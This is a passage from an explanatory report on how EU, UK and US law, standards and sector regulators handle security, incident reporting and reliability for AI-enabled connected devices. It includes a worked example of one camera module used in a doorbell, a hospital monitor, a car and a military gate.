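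The attacks on French refrigeration came a month after these duties began, and it is unclear how the duties apply to them. The head of ANSSI blamed weak passwords and exposed equipment. If that is right, there may have been no exploited product flaw to report. The attacks would probably still count as severe incidents, because the definition covers anything that could harm a product's ability to protect its important functions. A manufacturer could argue that the controllers worked as designed and that the owners had exposed them. The reports are not public, so outsiders do not know which view the manufacturers took.

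The Act also treats old products oddly. It does not require Danfoss to repair the AK-SC 355, which the company no longer supports. But if intruders exploited a flaw in that model, Danfoss would apparently have to report the attack within 24 hours and warn users.

### How the AI Act and liability law fit in

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It covers attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, which the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements does not mention.

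A product covered by both the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU AI Act can use one assessment for its security. The Cyber Resilience Act treats the product as meeting the security part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the general security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The second condition is important because a manufacturer could meet the general requirements with good passwords and signed updates without ever testing the product against adversarial patterns. The manufacturer must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices, so their manufacturers must prove compliance with Article 15 directly.

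A law published in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, the date the original Act set for systems already on the market.

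The same law narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. The AI that tunes a supermarket freezer is hard to classify because it optimises energy use, but thawed food can make people ill. The separate limiter described earlier strengthens the argument that the AI is not a safety component, because the limiter keeps the food safe when the AI fails.

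Buyers should also ask when a device model first went on sale. Cooley explains that if one unit of a model reached the market lawfully before the AI Act deadline, the manufacturer may keep selling that model without the new duties, provided the design does not change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act makes no such exception, so each unit sold after December 2027 must comply, even if the design is old.

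The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. The manufacturer can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply a security update. Its liability is not reduced if a hacker exploited the defect.

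Only individuals can claim under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. A family injured by a boiler that a defective assistant overheated could sue, but a supermarket could not recover the cost of thawed food that way. It would have to rely on its contract, its insurance or other national law.

### Britain, the United States and the voluntary baselines

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 2024 and is much shorter. Each device needs its own password or one that the user sets. The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long security updates will continue, but the law sets no minimum period. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's requirement to report exploited flaws within 24 hours.

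These three duties come from EN 303 645, a baseline for consumer IoT devices from the European standards body ETSI. The standard has thirteen groups of provisions, and British law made only parts of the first three compulsory. Another group recommends that devices cope with network and power outages. Following that recommendation would have helped the owners of the Eight Sleep beds.

ETSI also has a baseline for AI, EN 304 223, with thirteen principles covering a system from design to the end of its life. It covers indirect prompt injection, which the ITU's list of threats omits. Under it, developers should publish fingerprints of model files so that others can check what they received. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Buyers of AI-enabled devices can ask for both, because the IoT baseline has little on models and the AI baseline is not specific to devices.

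The United States has no general law like the EU's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a baseline of six technical abilities that a connected device should have: a unique identity, configurable settings, data protection, controlled access to its interfaces, secure updates and a way to report its security status. Under a 2020 law, federal agencies may not buy devices that would prevent them from following NIST's guidelines, although officials can grant waivers. The rule influences manufacturers that sell to the government, but households have no such protection unless their state has its own law.

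#### The Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary US label for consumer devices that pass laboratory tests against NIST's standards. The Biden administration announced it in 2023, but the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the company leading it, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026). UL Solutions withdrew, and the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it in April 2026 (Smith, *FCC Names ioXt Alliance Lead Administrator for Cyber Trust Mark Program*, 2026).

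On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on how to run the Cyber Trust Mark programme. It proposed making manufacturers renew certification every three years and is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home cameras and children's products. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the FCC hopes to see labels on products in 2027, but the security controls and testing methods still need to be worked out. A June 2025 executive order kept a plan to require the label on consumer devices that federal agencies buy from 4 January 2027, though labels will almost certainly not be available by then.

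Medical devices, vehicles and industrial products cannot carry the label. Manufacturers get no legal protection if a labelled product is hacked. Legal 500 notes that a company must weigh the label's marketing advantage against the risk that a customer will cite it in a lawsuit. That risk could discourage participation, although a label that protected manufacturers from claims would be worth less to buyers.

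### Hospitals and roads

#### Medical devices

In the United States, the FDA can refuse to clear a connected medical device that lacks a security plan. Since March 2023, manufacturers have had to show how they will find and fix flaws after sale, to supply patches, and to list the device's software components. Critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible, outside the normal update schedule.

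The FDA also has a useful method for changing AI models. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. It describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining a breathing monitor on images from darker wards.
2. It sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will release the update.
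3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one. This is stricter than letting the manufacturer decide afterwards whether an update was minor, and faster than a full review each time. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them before the first assessment. A buyer in any sector could ask for the same three-part plan in a contract.

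Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious public harm. EU rules generally allow 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. These duties apply whether or not an attacker caused the problem, so they would cover the glucose sensors that showed falsely low readings.

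#### Vehicles

The EU, Japan and other places have adopted two United Nations regulations on vehicles. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, to assess and test the vehicle's protection, and to keep monitoring for attacks. Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must work out whether each update affects a part of the vehicle that authorities approved, and a failed update must leave the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state. In the EU, both have applied to all new vehicles since July 2024.

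The United States has not adopted these regulations. Its manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. Manufacturers must notify the road safety regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, but they can spend months investigating before they decide.

### Worked example: one vision module in four products

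Suppose a supplier sells a small camera with a compressed AI model that detects people and tracks their movements. A doorbell uses the camera to announce visitors, a hospital monitor uses it to raise an alarm if a patient stops breathing, and a car uses it to brake for pedestrians. An American military base uses it to keep a vehicle barrier open while somebody is underneath. The table shows the EU rules that will apply to the first three products once all the dates above have passed, and American practice for the barrier.

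| | Doorbell | Hospital monitor | Car | Military gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The manufacturer, if it follows EU standards in full; otherwise an independent body | An independent body designated by a government | A national vehicle approval authority | A military official who accepts the risk |
| What must be tested | Security | Security, clinical performance, accuracy and robustness | Security, updates and braking in set scenarios | Whatever the contract and military rules specify |
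| Who learns of an attack | National response team and ENISA, within 24 hours; affected users | Medical device regulator, within 2 to 15 days, if it caused or could have caused serious harm | Approval authority, at least once a year, or immediately if the risk is serious | The chain of command, under internal rules |
| Who learns if the model fails with nobody attacking | Product safety authority, if the doorbell is dangerous or has hurt someone | The same regulator, on the same terms | Approval authority, immediately, if the risk is serious | The chain of command, under internal rules |

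In the United States, the first three columns would look different. The doorbell would need the usual radio approval but no security check before sale. The FDA would review the monitor, and the carmaker would certify its own car. The gate falls outside the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons because a barrier is not a weapon.

#### A flaw reported for the doorbell but not for the car

If criminals found a way to replace the module's model file over the network and used it on doorbells, the doorbell's manufacturer would have 24 hours to send a warning. That is the shortest deadline for any of the three civilian products, although the doorbell is the least dangerous of them. The car's manufacturer might not know that its cars share the flaw, and the reporting rules do not appear to give vehicle or medical regulators an automatic copy of the doorbell report.

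The Cyber Resilience Act partly solves this. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maker, and a module sold separately is a product under the Act. The module's maker would then have to warn its own affected users, which arguably include the car and monitor companies. But it is safer for contracts to give every buyer of the module the right to hear about an exploited flaw within 24 hours, whichever product the attackers used.

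#### A model that fails with nobody attacking it

The supplier might also send out a new version of the model that often misses people in dark coats. There has been no attack, and every device is online and running the approved file. An incident under the Cyber Resilience Act does not strictly require an attacker, since the early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. An update that disabled thousands of doorbells might therefore count. A doorbell that runs normally but gives wrong answers probably does not, because its data and functions are still available and nobody has tampered with them.

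The AI Act's rule on serious incidents seems to fit better, but it would add almost nothing for the four products. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report, normally within 15 days, a malfunction that causes death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property or the environment. The doorbell is probably not high-risk, because it detects people without identifying them. For medical devices, the rule covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical law has its own reporting rules. Cars follow vehicle law, and the AI Act excludes purely military systems.

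The monitor and the car are still subject to their own safety rules, whatever the cause. Those rules usually depend on somebody recognising a serious harm or risk. If the car's model misses 2% of pedestrians in the dark instead of 1%, drivers will usually brake themselves, and no single near miss will look like a defect. None of the rules described here specifies how far accuracy must fall before a manufacturer has to report it. Voluntary reporting of near misses also won't be available on the EU's new website until a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

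A contract can also fill this gap, for example by requiring the supplier to tell every customer within three days if the error rate in any agreed condition, such as darkness, rises by half or more. To detect such a rise, the supplier would need the random samples and hand-labelled images described in the section on reliability.

#### Adversarial patterns

The rules on adversarial inputs are poorly matched to the risk. Of the four products, only the hospital monitor will come under a law that explicitly mentions such inputs, although it watches a patient in a ward with few strangers. The doorbell and the car are more exposed because they face the street, where anyone can hold up a printed pattern. Their manufacturers must assess security risks in general, so a careful manufacturer would include such patterns. An official braking test uses standard dummies and does not show how the car responds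 to an attacker.

### What the IoT Advisory Board proposed

In October 2024, the IoT Advisory Board, a NIST-managed US panel of sixteen members from outside the federal government, published a report on connected devices across all sectors. It concluded that the Internet of Things had grown more slowly than expected and explained why in 26 findings, according to Covington & Burling's *NIST Report and Recommendations on Fostering Development of the Internet of Things* (2024).

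The Board made 104 recommendations. Rogerson (2024), in *Lack of trust holds back IoT, says US report*, lists their six themes as the economy, adoption, infrastructure, trust, the workforce and government leadership. The obstacles included a shortage of skilled workers, vulnerable chip supplies, and worries about privacy and security. The Board found that AI was critical to getting more value from connected devices, but that significant problems had to be solved first.

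The Board's idea of trust was broader than the one in most security laws. It wanted devices that resist intruders, algorithms that are "accurate and explainable", and outcomes that are safe, consistent and reliable. By that standard, the model that misses people in dark coats would fail even though nobody had attacked it.

The Board also proposed a national strategy for the Internet of Things and better provenance records, which show where a product and its parts come from. For an AI-enabled device, a useful record would list the chips, the firmware, the original model, the data used to adapt it and the tool that compressed it. The component list that the EU will require covers software, but it is unclear how far manufacturers must trace a model's origins. With a fuller record, the car company in the example could have checked in minutes whether its cars contained the faulty version.

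The Board could only advise. It delivered its report to a working group of federal agencies, and two years later there seems to be no national strategy. The most visible federal step since then has been the Cyber Trust Mark, which was on hold for much of that time. The report's 104 recommendations, on everything from farming to workforce training, also made it easy for agencies to pick the few that suited them. A shorter list with a named agency and a deadline for each item might have achieved more.

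### One rulebook or many regulators

A single set of rules for all connected products would avoid duplicate testing. The module in the example has the same code and the same flaws in all four products, so testing its update process four times wastes money. Some products are also hard to assign to one sector. A fitness band that measures heart rate may be a consumer product, while a similar one that claims to detect an irregular rhythm is a medical device. Industrial plants have their own safety rules, but the security agencies' principles for AI in them are not binding.

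The argument for sector regulators is that the right behaviour depends on how a device is used. A faulty car should usually stop, while a medical monitor has to keep working. Regulators also need to know what people do with the device, because an automatic update at 3 am is convenient for a doorbell but could interrupt a monitor while a patient is asleep. A single rule for all these devices would be too vague to help or, if it were strict enough for a car, far too strict for a lamp.

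The EU has recently moved towards sector rules for AI. The 2026 amendments exempted machinery, including many industrial robots, from most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions and left it to the EU's machinery law, because manufacturers faced two overlapping assessments. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and robot buyers depend on these being as demanding as the provisions they replace. The Commission proposed a similar change for medical devices in December 2025. If it is adopted, the hospital monitor, the only one of the four products explicitly required to withstand adversarial inputs, could lose that requirement.

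There is no good evidence on which approach prevents more harm. The EU's main duties have not started, Britain's law is under three years old, and nobody seems to have compared matched products under different rules. The argument for a shared baseline with added sector rules therefore rests mostly on which risks depend on how a device is used.

Requirements for passwords, signed updates, component lists and support dates vary little between sectors. A hidden login is equally unacceptable in a freezer and a heart monitor, so one rule can cover both. What the AI may do without approval, how accurate it must be and how it should behave when it fails depend heavily on the sector, and that sector's regulator is better placed to decide them.

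The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission exclude further products only if their sector's rules give the same or a higher level of protection. This test could also be applied to the existing exemptions for medical devices and vehicles, which did not have to pass it. Doing so would show, for example, whether a yearly report on attacks against cars gives at least as much protection as the 24-hour warning required for doorbells. It would not require a new regulator, and sectors that already have stronger rules would not have to change anything.

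Incident reports are the best candidate for a common system because their value comes from reaching people in other sectors. A manufacturer could file one report, and the receiving team could forward it to every regulator that oversees products containing the same component. Harm or the risk of it should trigger a report, whatever the cause, since a pedestrian the model fails to detect is in the same danger whether the model was attacked or badly trained. Each sector would still have to set its own threshold, because regulators would get more reports than they could handle if every misread image counted.
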